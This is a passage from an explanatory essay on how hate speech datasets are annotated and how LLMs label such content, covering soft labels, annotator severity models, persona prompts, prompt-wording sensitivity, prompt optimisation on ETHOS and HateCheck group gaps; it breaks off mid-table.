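Some datasets, such as ETHOS, keep the share of annotators who said "hate", known as a soft label. Training on such labels changes what a model learns. A common measure of error in training is cross-entropy,

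−[*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)],

where *q* is the label and *p* is the model's probability of "hate". It is lowest when *p* equals *q*. For the comment about the neighbours, the majority label is 1 and the soft label is 0.6.

| Model's probability of "hate" | Error with the majority label | Error with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.23 |

When annotators are divided over a comment, training on the majority label rewards the model for being nearly certain about it, while training on the soft label penalises that confidence.

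A soft label still doesn't show who cast each vote. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, 13% of participants were Black. Among panels of five drawn at random from such a pool, about half would have no Black member and only 2% would have a Black majority. A view shared by most Black annotators could therefore be outvoted on nearly every panel without anyone noticing.

### One written rule, or a record of many views?

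Röttger and colleagues distinguish two ways to build a dataset. In the prescriptive approach, annotators apply one written rule, and the researchers treat disagreement as a mistake by an annotator or a flaw in the rule. In the descriptive approach, annotators give their own opinions and the dataset preserves them.

A written rule suits a platform, which has to decide whether a comment stays up and should treat similar cases alike. The rule is also public, at least in principle, so a user whose post is removed can read it, argue that the moderator misapplied it, or campaign to change it. Users can't do this when the decision rests on the unstated preferences of five anonymous annotators.

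Someone has to write the labelling rule, and agreement among annotators doesn't make it fair. If the rule leaves out caste, well-trained annotators will agree almost perfectly that an insult about caste isn't hate speech. People who are rarely consulted when companies write policies may find their objections treated as errors in the dataset. Annotators also use their own judgement where the rule has gaps.

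Descriptive labels avoid presenting a contested opinion as a fact. They make it possible to ask which users would object to a decision, and how many. They can also improve models. *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which models fine-tuned on soft labels did better than those fine-tuned on majority labels.

Five opinions are too few to measure how a group views a comment. It takes roughly 96 members of a group to estimate, within 10 percentage points, what share of that group finds a single comment hateful. Sap and colleagues had enough people, but only for 15 posts. Without a rule to check labels against, it is also hard to tell a mistake from a sincere minority view, and some sincere views are prejudiced. If people who deny that racism exists rate racist posts as harmless, an accurate record of opinion includes their ratings, and someone still has to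 decide how much weight those ratings deserve.

Röttger and colleagues don't think either approach is better in general, but they argue that researchers should choose one. If annotators get a vague definition and their votes are then merged, the resulting dataset is neither a consistent application of a rule nor a useful survey of their views. That criticism seems right, and the second row of their results table is good evidence for it.

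Kennedy and colleagues take a middle course. Their annotators answered ten questions about each comment, for instance whether it insults, dehumanises or calls for violence. A statistical model then separates how hateful the comment is from how readily each annotator says so. For a question with two possible answers, it amounts to

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *θ* − *δ* − *α*,

where *p* is the probability of the more hateful answer, *θ* is the comment's hatefulness, *δ* is how much hatefulness the question requires, and *α* is the annotator's severity. Somewhat confusingly, annotators with a high severity flag less. If *θ* − *δ* is 0.5, an annotator with a severity of −1 says yes 82% of the time and one with a severity of 1 says yes 38% of the time. Their different answers are exactly what the model expects, so neither counts as a mistake. What it needs is for each person to be consistent.

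This corrects for annotators who are strict or lenient about everything, but many are strict about some kinds of comment and lenient about others. Sap and colleagues found that people with traditional values rated anti-Black posts as less offensive than others did (a correlation of −0.21) and posts with swear words as more offensive (0.25). A single severity score averages these tendencies, so it may not describe either one. Researchers can add terms for the kind of comment or the group it targets, but each term requires more labels.

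### Can a language model stand in for a group?

Collecting enough votes from every group is expensive, so researchers have tried to get them from LLMs. Muscato and colleagues tested whether four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters could predict how a panel of annotators would split, using three English datasets in which several people had labelled each text. Depending on the prompt, the model had to give one label, a separate label for each annotator, or a probability for each answer.

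The models were poor at imitating a panel of annotators. Their separate labels tended to be unanimous, and their probabilities clustered around a few pairs such as 0.9 and 0.1. On two of the three datasets, when the prompt contained no examples, asking for a single label and reading the probability the model assigned to it gave a better estimate of the annotators' split.

Telling a model to consider several perspectives helped it predict the majority label. On 168 tweets about Brexit, the instruction raised a DeepSeek model's macro-F1 from 47% to 65%, while accuracy stayed at 89%. A program that always answered "not hate" would also have a macro-F1 of 47%, so the instruction apparently led a model that had flagged almost nothing to find some of the hateful tweets. This improvement isn't evidence that the model represented anyone's perspective.

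A more direct method is a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a member of a group. Das and colleagues did this with ETHOS, but had no labels from the groups themselves. *Hate Personified* (Masud, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used CREHate, but compared each persona's answers with the majority label rather than the group's own labels. With the instruction "Suppose you are a person who is" followed by a gender, GPT-3.5 flagged 46% of posts as a man and 58% as a non-binary person. When the prompt instead said that such a person had labelled the post as not hateful, the order reversed, to 44% for the man and 38% for the non-binary person. Lower totals are to be expected, because the second prompt suggests an answer, but the reversal is harder to reconcile with the model having a stable picture of either group. Masud and colleagues warn against using LLMs as substitutes for demographic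 groups.

Naming a country in the prompt doesn't bring GPT-4's labels closer to those of that country's annotators either. Without a country in the prompt, GPT-4 matched the American majority on 80.6% of CREHate posts and the Singaporean majority on 74.7%. When Lee and colleagues asked whether each post was hateful "in Singapore", agreement with the Singaporean majority fell slightly, to 73.3%. Adding country names changed between 6.5% and 8% of GPT-4's labels.

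Personas can also exaggerate differences between people. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* asked 293 people to label 20 tweets chosen from the Davidson dataset and report their Myers–Briggs personality type. ESFP and ENFP participants both called between 60% and 68% of the tweets hate speech. But when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model labelled about 20,600 tweets from the same dataset using each of these personas, the two sets of labels differed on 63% of the tweets. As an ESFP, the model favoured "yes" for every tweet, so as an ENFP it must have answered "no" to 63%. The human sample covers only 20 tweets and few people of each type, but it shows no gap close to that size.

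People with "feeling" personality types generally labelled more posts as hateful, whereas in the models the "thinking" and "judging" traits increased confidence that a post was hate speech.

Piot and Parapar compared personas with real members of the groups. They gave three models identities such as "woman" or "conservative". They also tried a vicarious prompt, in which a model playing a man, for example, is asked whether women would consider a comment hate speech. The table gives the kappa between the two groups in each pair, such as women and men.

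| Groups | People | Nemo, own persona | Llama 3.1, own persona | Llama 3.1, vicarious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| White and Black | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Christian and atheist | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Liberal and conservative | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Straight and gay | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Apart from politics, Nemo's personas disagreed with each other about as much as people do. Piot and Parapar suggest that this may be the best-calibrated setting, but the personas did not disagree about the same comments as people. When a later experiment compared the personas with the human majority, every kappa was between −0.05 and −0.01, no better than chance. Without a persona, Nemo's kappa with people was between 0.53 and 0.71, so either the personas destroyed this agreement or something went wrong in the later experiment.

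When Llama was prompted to judge as a man, its kappa with the women's majority label was 0.17. This rose to 0.44 with the vicarious prompt, which asked it to predict what women would say. But its kappa with the majority of all annotators also rose, from 0.17 to 0.37. Much of the improvement was therefore a general recovery from a persona prompt that had lowered agreement, rather than better prediction of women's views in particular. Llama's predictions for men and women were also more alike than the real labels, and Piot and Parapar acknowledge that this may understate real differences.

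Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, found that personas improved hate speech classification, but that models given personas did not match the corresponding groups. The models also flagged too much content with or without personas. On MHS, Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026) found that demographic personas made models less confident without bringing them closer to human labels.

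A model might still be able to estimate a group's view in some other way. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) examines when LLMs might do this better than people, using a more suitable test. Members of a group rate comments, and other participants and LLMs estimate what fraction of the group would call each comment toxic. A model has an advantage over a single annotator here. If 60% of a group finds a comment toxic, one member's yes or no is 40 or 60 points away from that figure, while a model that guesses 50% is 10 points away. But checking the model's estimates requires ratings from enough members of the group, which are the labels the model was supposed to replace.

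### When is a model wrong?

If a dataset's labels follow a written rule, a model that breaks the rule is wrong even if most people would agree with the model. But a model can be wrong about labels that record opinions only by someone's standard, so anyone who reports an error should state whose standard they used.

A model may also judge comments much as people do but use a different threshold for flagging them. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, placed nine LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on the severity scale that Kennedy and colleagues developed for people. All nine flagged more readily than the median human annotator. But a separate scale built from the LLMs' answers alone ranked comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (rank correlation 0.92). Many of these models' "false positives" may therefore be comments that a stricter but ordinary human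 annotator would also flag. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less.

These models weren't uniformly strict, so a single new threshold wouldn't fully correct their differences from people. They gave the overall label "hate speech" especially readily but were less likely than people to label a comment as dehumanising a group or calling for violence, apparently because they applied those criteria more literally. Their thresholds also shifted with the group that a comment targeted. A platform would also have to decide whose threshold to aim for.

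## How much does the wording of the prompt change the labels?

Small changes in how a model is asked to label text can change the labels a great deal. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven LLMs label the same 3,000 tweets from the Davidson dataset in twelve slightly different ways, with the same definition of hate speech each time. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the setup.

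Part of that range comes from the choice of model. The rest comes from decisions that a paper might mention only briefly, such as whether to send the tweets one at a time or in batches. A user can also paraphrase the question, rewrite the definition, add examples or rename the permitted answers. The experiments with invented identities showed that giving the model a persona also changes its labels.

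### Random variation and a shifted boundary

A model may label the comment about the unpunctual neighbours "hate" on Monday and "not hate" on Tuesday, either because it sampled a different answer from the same probabilities or because a change in the prompt altered the probabilities.

Suppose a model labels a post "hate" in 73% of runs with one prompt and 38% with a reworded one. Single runs vary with both prompts, but the majority label over many runs will be "hate" with the first and "not hate" with the second. Adding more runs makes each majority label more stable but doesn't resolve the disagreement. At a temperature near zero, each prompt would almost always give the same label, and the two prompts would still disagree.

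If a new prompt moves the scores of all comments in the same direction, it has the same effect as changing the threshold, and the share of flagged comments rises or falls. If it moves some scores up and others down, many labels can change while the share stays the same. For the same number of changed labels, kappa differs little between the two cases.

| | Flagged by A only | Flagged by B only | Share flagged by A | Share flagged by B | Kappa |
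|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in both directions | 50 | 50 | 30% | 30% | 0.76 |
| Changes in one direction | 0 | 100 | 30% | 40% | 0.78 |

A researcher estimating how common hate speech is can ignore the first kind of disagreement, but the second changes the estimate by a third. Both kinds give a user whose comment is removed the same reason to complain.

Reiter and colleagues measured random variation by running every setup three times at a temperature of 1. They compared setups using the most common label from the three runs, which removes much of the randomness. The table gives each model's average kappa for hate speech and offensive language combined, and the share of tweets whose hate speech label changed between setups.

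| Model | Same setup, repeated | Different setups | Human majority | Hate labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 15% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 30% |
| Llama 4 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 36% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 72% |

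Llama 4 almost always gave the same label when the same prompt was run again, but nearly a third of its hate labels depended on the setup. A team that only reran the same prompt would have missed this. Llama 3.1 8B often gave different labels even with an identical prompt, so noise may account for much of its 72% figure.

### Batches, the order of questions and confidence scores

Reiter and colleagues had models judge each tweet for offensive language and for hate speech. They asked the two questions in separate calls or together, with either one first. They sent tweets singly or in fixed batches of six, and in half of the setups they also asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100%. These are all reasonable choices. Batching, for example, cut the cost by about 76%.

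The changes had large effects on hate speech labels, but in opposite directions for different models, so the average effects are small. On average, sending tweets in batches raised the share flagged by 1.8 percentage points, and asking for confidence lowered it by 1.0. The next table gives the share that each model flagged in the simplest setup (separate questions, single tweets, no confidence score) and the estimated effect of each change, in percentage points.

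| Model | Simplest setup | Offensive language asked first | Hate speech asked first | Six tweets at once | Confidence requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17% | +1.4 | +0.4 | +3.6 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43% | −5.5 | −3.3 | −3.3 | +2.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 34% | −2.6 | +2.3 | −2.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 | 35% | +7.5 | +3.8 | −0.8 | +2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | +4.9 | +0.1 | −4.2 | +1.0 |
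| Mistral Large 3 | 24% | +11.7 | +0.4 | +8.8 | +1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | −1.4 | −8.8 | +11.0 | −12.3 |

Mistral Large flagged about 50% more tweets as hate speech when it first had to decide whether they were offensive. When a model answers two questions in one reply, its first answer becomes part of the text from which it predicts the second. Mistral Large may therefore have treated "offensive" as a step towards "hate speech", while GPT-4o-mini, which flagged fewer tweets in the same setup, may have treated the two as alternatives. The experiment can't confirm either explanation, but it does show that a correction developed for one model could make another worse.

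Asking for a confidence score changed some labels, and the scores also depended on the setup. For offensive language, stated confidence was on average 6.6 points lower when the same tweets were given in batches. Reiter and colleagues conclude that confidence scores are no substitute for comparing setups. They are right about estimates of how common hate speech is, because a low score doesn't show which way the labels would move.

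The models' own confidence scores are more useful, however, for finding hate labels that change between setups. When a tweet whose label changed was paired with one whose label did not, GPT-5.4 gave the first lower confidence in about 93% of pairs. The figure for Llama 3.1 8B was 68%, compared with 50% expected by chance. A reviewer with limited time could reasonably start with the labels to which GPT-5.4 gave the lowest confidence.

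### Paraphrases and the names of the answers

Unlike Reiter and colleagues, who kept the wording fixed, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) changed it systematically in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*. They studied related tasks rather than hate speech detection, namely rating how offensive or polite a text is, detecting irony and naming an emotion. Starting from a plain question with a list of permitted labels, they replaced verbs and nouns with synonyms, added typing errors, reversed the list, renamed the labels or inserted definitions. Five open models answered each version 100 times per text.

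To measure a change, Li and colleagues compared the two sets of 100 answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the shares of each answer under the two prompts and *M* is their average, it is

½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*),

summed over the possible answers. It is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they move apart.

Superficial changes to the prompt, such as synonyms, generally affected the labels less than changes that might alter the question's meaning. Renaming the answers or replacing them with a numerical scale had the largest effect, while adding definitions or asking for confidence or a justification had a moderate one. Reversing or shuffling the list of labels does not change the meaning, but it had more effect than Li and colleagues had expected. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, was the most stable.

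Some of the label effect is unavoidable. If people or models use a seven-point scale instead of five named levels, their answers can't be distributed in quite the same way, and "strong" needn't mean the same as "offensive". Hate speech labels carry a similar risk even when they seem interchangeable, because a model could easily apply a different threshold for "hateful" than for "violates the policy".

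### Definitions

Melis and colleagues found 14 elements in existing definitions of hate speech that can be combined with one another. They used 12 of them, leaving out examples and references to laws, to write definitions in nearly identical language, so that two prompts might differ by only one sentence. They also tested each dataset's own definition and a prompt with no definition. The test texts were 3,901 items each from HateCheck, Dynamic and MHS, about 68% of them hateful.

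The table gives the macro-F1 in per cent without a definition and, in brackets, the lowest and highest scores among 18 definitions.

| Model | HateCheck | Dynamic | MHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 84.8 (76.0–80.1) | 72.1 (71.8–74.2) | 75.9 (69.1–74.7) |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 78.6 (73.9–81.7) | 56.1 (53.0–62.2) | 79.1 (75.6–78.2) |
| Flan-T5-XL | 72.2 (74.4–76.3) | 61.0 (62.3–64.2) | 74.2 (74.3–75.5) |

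Adding any of the 18 definitions to the prompt improved Flan-T5's score on every dataset, though by about a point at most on MHS, but lowered Llama 3's score on HateCheck and MHS. Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 had seen HateCheck during training, which would explain its unusually good score there without a definition. A dataset's own definition never gave the best result. Paschalides and colleagues also got mixed results from definitions.

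A definition more predictably changes the kind of error the model makes. Melis and colleagues added a sentence to Mistral's prompt saying that hate speech can be implicit, through irony, stereotypes or misinformation. In another version, they added an exception for attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions. They measured error rates on three groups of HateCheck sentences.

| Added to the definition | Harmless but misleading | Hateful, with altered spelling | Hateful, phrased indirectly |
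|---|---|---|---|
| Hate can be implicit | 28% | 20% | 16% |
| Exception for personality and opinions | 23% | 29% | 27% |
| Both | 26% | 24% | 22% |

The exception made Mistral less likely to flag sentences in general. It wrongly flagged fewer harmless sentences but missed more misspelled hate speech, even though the exception has nothing to do with spelling. The sentence about implicit hate had the opposite effect, and with both additions the error rates fell in between. The added sentences therefore seem to have worked partly as instructions and partly by changing how readily Mistral flagged any sentence. A moderator who adds an exception to protect political opinions might not expect the model to also miss more hate speech like "I h4te immigrants".

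Two definitions with the same elements can also produce different scores. Melis and colleagues classify the MHS definition as containing the same elements as one they constructed. Llama 3 scored 74.2% with the MHS definition and 72.0% with the constructed one, while Flan-T5 did slightly better with the constructed one. The definitions aren't exact paraphrases, so a difference in meaning may account for some of the difference in scores.

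A model's scores can stay stable while its labels change, because many random changes can cancel out in the total. On Dynamic, Flan-T5 gave the same answer in all three runs for only 58 to 68% of the texts, yet its macro-F1 varied by less than two points across the 18 definitions. All three models are small by current standards, and Melis and colleagues used fairly high temperatures, so these figures are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

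### Examples and written reasoning

The choice of labelled examples made a large difference to GPT-3's accuracy on ETHOS, but adding examples had a much smaller effect in a later test. In *Efficient and Accurate Prompt Optimization*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave ByteDance's model Doubao-Pro six ETHOS prompts, with and without five labelled comments similar to the one it had to judge. Adding the comments changed the F1 by between −0.8 and +1.5 points on 200 test comments. One point of accuracy on a test of this size is two comments, so most of these changes are too small to interpret. Some of the prompts probably contained examples already, which would leave less to gain from adding more.

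Yan and colleagues used one method to select examples and did not compare several random sets, so their results don't show that the choice of examples no longer matters. Examples similar to the comment being labelled are also more likely than random ones to show the model how the annotators treated a borderline case.

A much shorter addition to the prompt had a larger effect. Doubao-Pro reached an F1 of 93.0% with the plain question "Is the following text hate speech?". When Yan and colleagues added "Let's think step by step", a standard phrase for eliciting written reasoning, the F1 fell to 84.5%. The same phrase raised the model's score on a navigation puzzle by more than twelve points. Reasoning helps when a question has intermediate steps to work out. When the model is judging hate speech, reasoning may instead lead it to infer hostile implications that the annotators didn't see, or to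 end without a clear "yes" or "no". Yan and colleagues don't report which errors increased.

### Do people react to the same changes?

Question order and wording affect people's survey answers, so people might share some of a model's sensitivity to prompt wording. Li and colleagues tested this by giving people the same altered instructions for the offensiveness and emotion tasks. Ten annotators judged each text under each version, and no annotator saw more than one version of a task.

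Changing the instructions produced an average divergence from the original labels of 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the models. But the human figure is based on ten answers per text, against 100 for a model, so chance affects it more. If a population were evenly divided on a yes-or-no question, two panels of ten people would give different numbers of yeses about 82% of the time even with identical instructions, so the divergence would usually be above zero even if the wording had no effect. The variation between versions of the instructions is more informative. The standard deviation of the divergence across versions was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for the models. People's labels shifted by about the same amount whatever the change, while the models' labels barely moved for some changes and moved a lot for others.

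Li and colleagues conclude that people cope better than models with typing errors and reversed labels. The effects on people may be smaller, but reversing the list still significantly changed their ratings of offensiveness, and misspelled labels significantly changed their choice of emotion. New label names, a different scale, definitions and a request for confidence also changed the offensiveness ratings. Capital letters and swapping "or" for "and" had no clear effect. About one false positive is expected in 18 such tests, so the weaker results may be due to chance.

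Reiter and colleagues provide the best comparison of people and LLMs on hate speech itself. They reanalysed 44,900 human ratings of their 3,000 tweets, collected with five versions of the task. The share of tweets that people labelled as hate speech had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across these versions. For the LLMs, it was 5.1 points across the six setups without confidence scores, 1.9 times the human figure. The ratio for offensive language was 1.4. The gap appears wider in the paper's abstract because the comparison there includes the setups with confidence scores, which people never had to give. Even without those setups, the comparison is approximate because people and models didn't receive the same versions of the task.

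The same change to the instructions can also move people's and LLMs' labels in opposite directions. Asking about offensive language and hate speech together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points, but raised the share that LLMs called offensive by 2.7 points. Testing instructions on people therefore won't show how a model will respond to them.

People change their labels a great deal when an instruction gives them a different rule, as the annotators with detailed guidelines did in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. This sensitivity is desirable in both people and models. The problem is that changing the batch size or adding a question can change an LLM's labels as much as changing the definition does.

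### Searching for a better prompt on ETHOS

A program can try many wordings of a prompt and keep the best. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) did this with ETHOS and GPT-3.5 in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. An engineer wrote the starting prompt in one quick pass, and it asked "Is the following text hate speech?", requested a yes or no, and included two labelled comments.

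The program runs the current prompt on a batch of labelled comments and collects the errors. It shows them to the model, four at a time, and asks why the prompt might have led to them. Pryzant and colleagues call the resulting criticisms "gradients", by loose analogy with the calculations used to train neural networks. The program then asks the model to rewrite the prompt in response to each criticism and to paraphrase the rewritten versions. It tests the candidates on small random samples, testing the promising ones more, and carries the best four into the next round, for six rounds in all.

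In one published example, GPT-3.5 flagged as hateful a comment that ETHOS labels as not hateful. The comment angrily criticized a lenient prison sentence in New Zealand and asked sarcastically whether Muslim lives didn't matter. The model's feedback was that the prompt assumed hate speech was always explicit. The new prompt asked whether the text contained language that "targets a group of people" because of religion, gender or other characteristics. This hardly addresses the feedback and, taken literally, doesn't even require hostility. Pryzant and colleagues acknowledge that the program's new prompts sometimes don't reflect the feedback and instead draw on what the model already associates with the term. The program keeps the prompts that score well, so it can improve the results without identifying why a prompt works.

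Accuracy on 150 test comments averaged 95% over twelve searches. A simpler program that paraphrased the prompt without criticizing it reached 94%, a difference of one and a half comments. Pryzant and colleagues note that scores on ETHOS stayed fairly stable during the search, perhaps because the starting prompt already suited the task.

The 95% probably overestimates how well one chosen prompt would do on new comments. According to the paper, its test scores are for the best of the final prompts, chosen by their results on the test comments, and the 95% appears to follow the same rule. Suppose each of four final prompts would be right on 93% of all similar comments. With 150 test comments, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points. The best of four independent scores is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the true value, so it would be about 95%.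 Real prompts share many of their errors, since the same model answers the same questions. If three quarters of the variance is shared, the excess falls by half, to about one point. That is as large as the advantage over plain paraphrasing, which presumably benefited from the same selection. The starting prompt did not benefit, because there was only one.

Pryzant and colleagues' standard error of 0.3 points doesn't account for this problem or for the small number of comments. The standard error for the paraphrasing program is only 0.1 points, which means that the twelve results typically differed by about half a comment. Results on fresh samples of 150 comments would have varied several times as much, so the searches must have used the same test comments.

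Those comments may also have been easy. In Das and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 matched only 72 to 81% of all ETHOS labels. Yan and colleagues, following earlier work in how they split the data, use 640 of the roughly 1,000 comments and don't explain what happened to the rest. If the missing comments are the ones crowd workers disagreed on, that would largely explain why even an unimproved prompt scored 93.0%.

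### What an optimised prompt has learned

Yan and colleagues extended the method of Pryzant and colleagues by storing useful criticisms and worked examples for reuse. Their final ETHOS prompt reached an F1 of 98.0%, against 96.5% for the older method and 93.0% for the plain question. It has a long definition, a note that white people and women can be targets, and three labelled sample comments, so it does more than reword the plain question. The prompt that the older method produced in the same study also contains labelled comments. *GAAPO* explicitly includes adding one to three labelled examples among its standard ways of changing a prompt.

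The five-point gain therefore combines better wording with more information about ETHOS. Some of that information applies to hate speech in general, but some reflects the habits of this dataset's annotators. Yan's prompt names autism as an example of a protected medical condition. That is an odd priority for a general definition, but it makes sense if the training comments included insults about autism. The same line might be useless or wrong on another platform.

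Two searches on the same dataset can also produce nearly opposite rules. Under the prompt that Cui and colleagues' search produced for Claude, a comment must dehumanise or threaten people to count as hate speech. Yan's prompt for Doubao-Pro includes derogatory comments, coded language and claims that one gender is superior. Both prompts raised the score. The most likely explanation is that Claude had been flagging too much and Doubao-Pro too little, so each search moved its model closer to the same labels. If so, an optimised prompt is partly a correction for one model's bias, and it would be a mistake to read it as a statement of what the annotators believed.

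In *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation*, Hazman, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested their search more strictly, using half of ETHOS to develop prompts, a fifth to choose between them and the remaining 30%, about 300 comments, only for the final test. Their program treats a prompt as a set of sections, applies edits such as deleting, swapping or paraphrasing passages, and combines the most successful prompts into new ones. They compared it with OPRO, an older method in which a model proposes new prompts given the scores of earlier ones.

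| Model | Hand-written prompt | After Hazman and colleagues' search | After OPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 70.3% | 77.3% | 59.7% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 39.1% | 81.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 83.0% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 89.0% | not tested | 89.7% |

Llama 3 gained 42 points, but its starting score of 39.1% was well below the 57% that a program gets by always answering "not hate". Misunderstanding hate speech is unlikely to explain a score that low. More probably, many of the model's answers weren't in the required format and counted as wrong. If so, the search mainly found a prompt that got the model to use the right format. For the two models that already did well with the hand-written prompt, the gain was 0.7 points, or two comments.

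OPRO's new prompt scored zero with Gemma 2 because it told the model to answer "Positive" or "Negative" instead of using the two permitted labels, so the scoring program rejected every answer. Gemma 2 may have recognised hate speech as well as before. When a score collapses after a prompt change, reading a few outputs can help distinguish a labelling error like this one from a change in the model's judgement.

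### Reading a score from a single prompt

A score from one prompt is a fair measurement of one particular system: this model, with this wording, batch size and answer format, on texts like those in the test. A platform that will run exactly that system may need little more. The score is much weaker evidence about the model in general. Depending on the setup, GPT-4o-mini's kappa with the human majority in the study by Reiter and colleagues lay between 0.41 and 0.62, and GPT-5.4's between 0.50 and 0.66. GPT-5.4 was better on average, but a researcher who happened to use an unfavourable setup for it and a favourable one for GPT-4o-mini could have reported the reverse. (These ranges combine hate speech and offensive language, so the setup isn't responsible for all of the spread.)

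Estimates of how common hate speech is are even more exposed. Reiter and colleagues split the uncertainty in the share of hateful tweets into four parts, which in percentage points have standard deviations of 0.86 for the sampling of tweets, 0.38 for repeated runs, 5.72 for the setup and 6.93 for the choice of model. Independent sources of error add up as squares:

√(0.86² + 0.38² + 5.72² + 6.93²) ≈ 9.0.

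The usual margin of error, based on sampling alone, would be ±1.7 points. With all sources of error included, it is ±17.7 points. Labelling more tweets reduces the sampling error but not the two larger sources. Reiter and colleagues express the difference as a 111-fold increase in variance, but this figure depends on the sample size. With 300 tweets, the increase would be only about 12-fold because the sampling error would be larger. The margins are also rough because they come from seven models that were not chosen at random, one of which was very erratic.

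Comparisons made with one fixed prompt are safer. If a prompt makes the share of flagged tweets five percentage points too high in both March and April, the change between the months is still correct. The comparison fails when the prompt affects the two months differently. If users switch from open slurs to code words in April, a prompt that mentions implicit hate might show no change, while one that doesn't might show a decline. Repeating either prompt many times would only make the result look more certain. Reiter and colleagues recommend trying at least two reasonable setups on the same texts before trusting a measured change, and more than two if the absolute level matters.

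## Is hate against some groups missed more often than against others?

Several systems miss hate against some groups more often than against others, but the groups affected differ between systems. Two LLMs tested in 2026 missed hateful sentences about women far more often than the same sentences about other groups. The commercial moderation services in a 2024 test mostly did well on texts about women and had more trouble with texts about gay, Jewish and disabled people. An overall score can hide such gaps. If a dataset contains equal amounts of hate against seven groups, a miss rate that is ten percentage points higher for one group raises the overall miss rate by only 1.4 points.

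### HateCheck and the classifiers of its time

Röttger and colleagues built HateCheck to show what kinds of text a detector gets wrong. They wrote 29 functional tests based on earlier research and interviews with 21 people from non-governmental organisations. Each test is a set of short sentences that checks one of the detector's abilities. Eighteen tests cover forms of hate, such as threats, profanity and misspelled abuse. The other eleven cover harmless sentences that look similar, such as a reply that quotes hate speech to condemn it. Most of the sentences come from templates like "I hate [GROUP]", which they filled in for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

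The tests covered two BERT classifiers and two commercial services. One BERT classifier made about twice as many errors on sentences about women as on sentences about other groups. Perspective API had no such systematic gap, though it did poorly on negation, reclaimed slurs and counterspeech.

Better training data soon raised the scores. For *Learning from the Worst* (2020), people wrote texts to fool a classifier, and the researchers retrained it on those texts and repeated the process. The second version labelled 91% of HateCheck's hateful cases correctly but only 67% of the harmless ones, while the fourth reached 95% and 93%. The researchers warn that some of their training texts targeted the same weaknesses as HateCheck, so the test wasn't fully independent. They also point out that HateCheck can reveal a weakness but not rule one out.

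### Changing only the group

In an identity-swap test, researchers change only the group that a sentence mentions. Without this control, a difference between groups is hard to interpret, because the hate against one group in a dataset may be subtler than the hate against another. In their work with ETHOS, Das and colleagues instead changed the identity that the model was told to adopt.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used the 421 HateCheck templates that have the same form and correct label for all seven groups. Filling in each group turns these 325 hateful and 96 harmless templates into 2,947 sentences. They gave all of HateCheck to four LLMs: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Tencent's Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The prompt asked for a label, a confidence score and a brief reason, without defining hate speech. All four models had a balanced accuracy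 above 0.95.

To compare groups, Wang and Song calculate each group's excess error,

Δ(*g*) = (1/*T*) Σ [*e*(*t*, *g*) − (1/(*G* − 1)) Σ *e*(*t*, *h*)],

where *e*(*t*, *g*) is 1 if the model gets template *t* wrong for group *g* and 0 if it gets it right. The outer sum runs over the *T* templates and the inner one over the other *G* − 1 groups. In words, it is the group's error on a template minus the average error of the other groups on the same template, averaged over all templates.

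Here is an invented example with four hateful templates and three groups, where 1 marks a miss.

| Template | Women | Muslims | Disabled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate [GROUP]" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "[GROUP] are disgusting" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "[GROUP] should not be allowed to vote" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't stand [GROUP] like you" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Excess error** | **+37.5 points** | **−37.5 points** | **0** |

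For women, the four differences are 0, 1 − 0 = 1, 0 and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which average 0.375. For disabled people they are 0, −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the excess is zero even though the model missed a sentence about them. The excesses of all groups always add to zero, so a negative value for Muslims may mean only that the model missed hate against another group.

### The gap for women

The next table gives the results for hateful templates, with 95% intervals in brackets. Wang and Song obtained the intervals by repeatedly drawing random sets of templates and recalculating the excess.

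| Model | Templates on which the answer depended on the group | Excess misses for women, in points | Excess misses for immigrants, in points |
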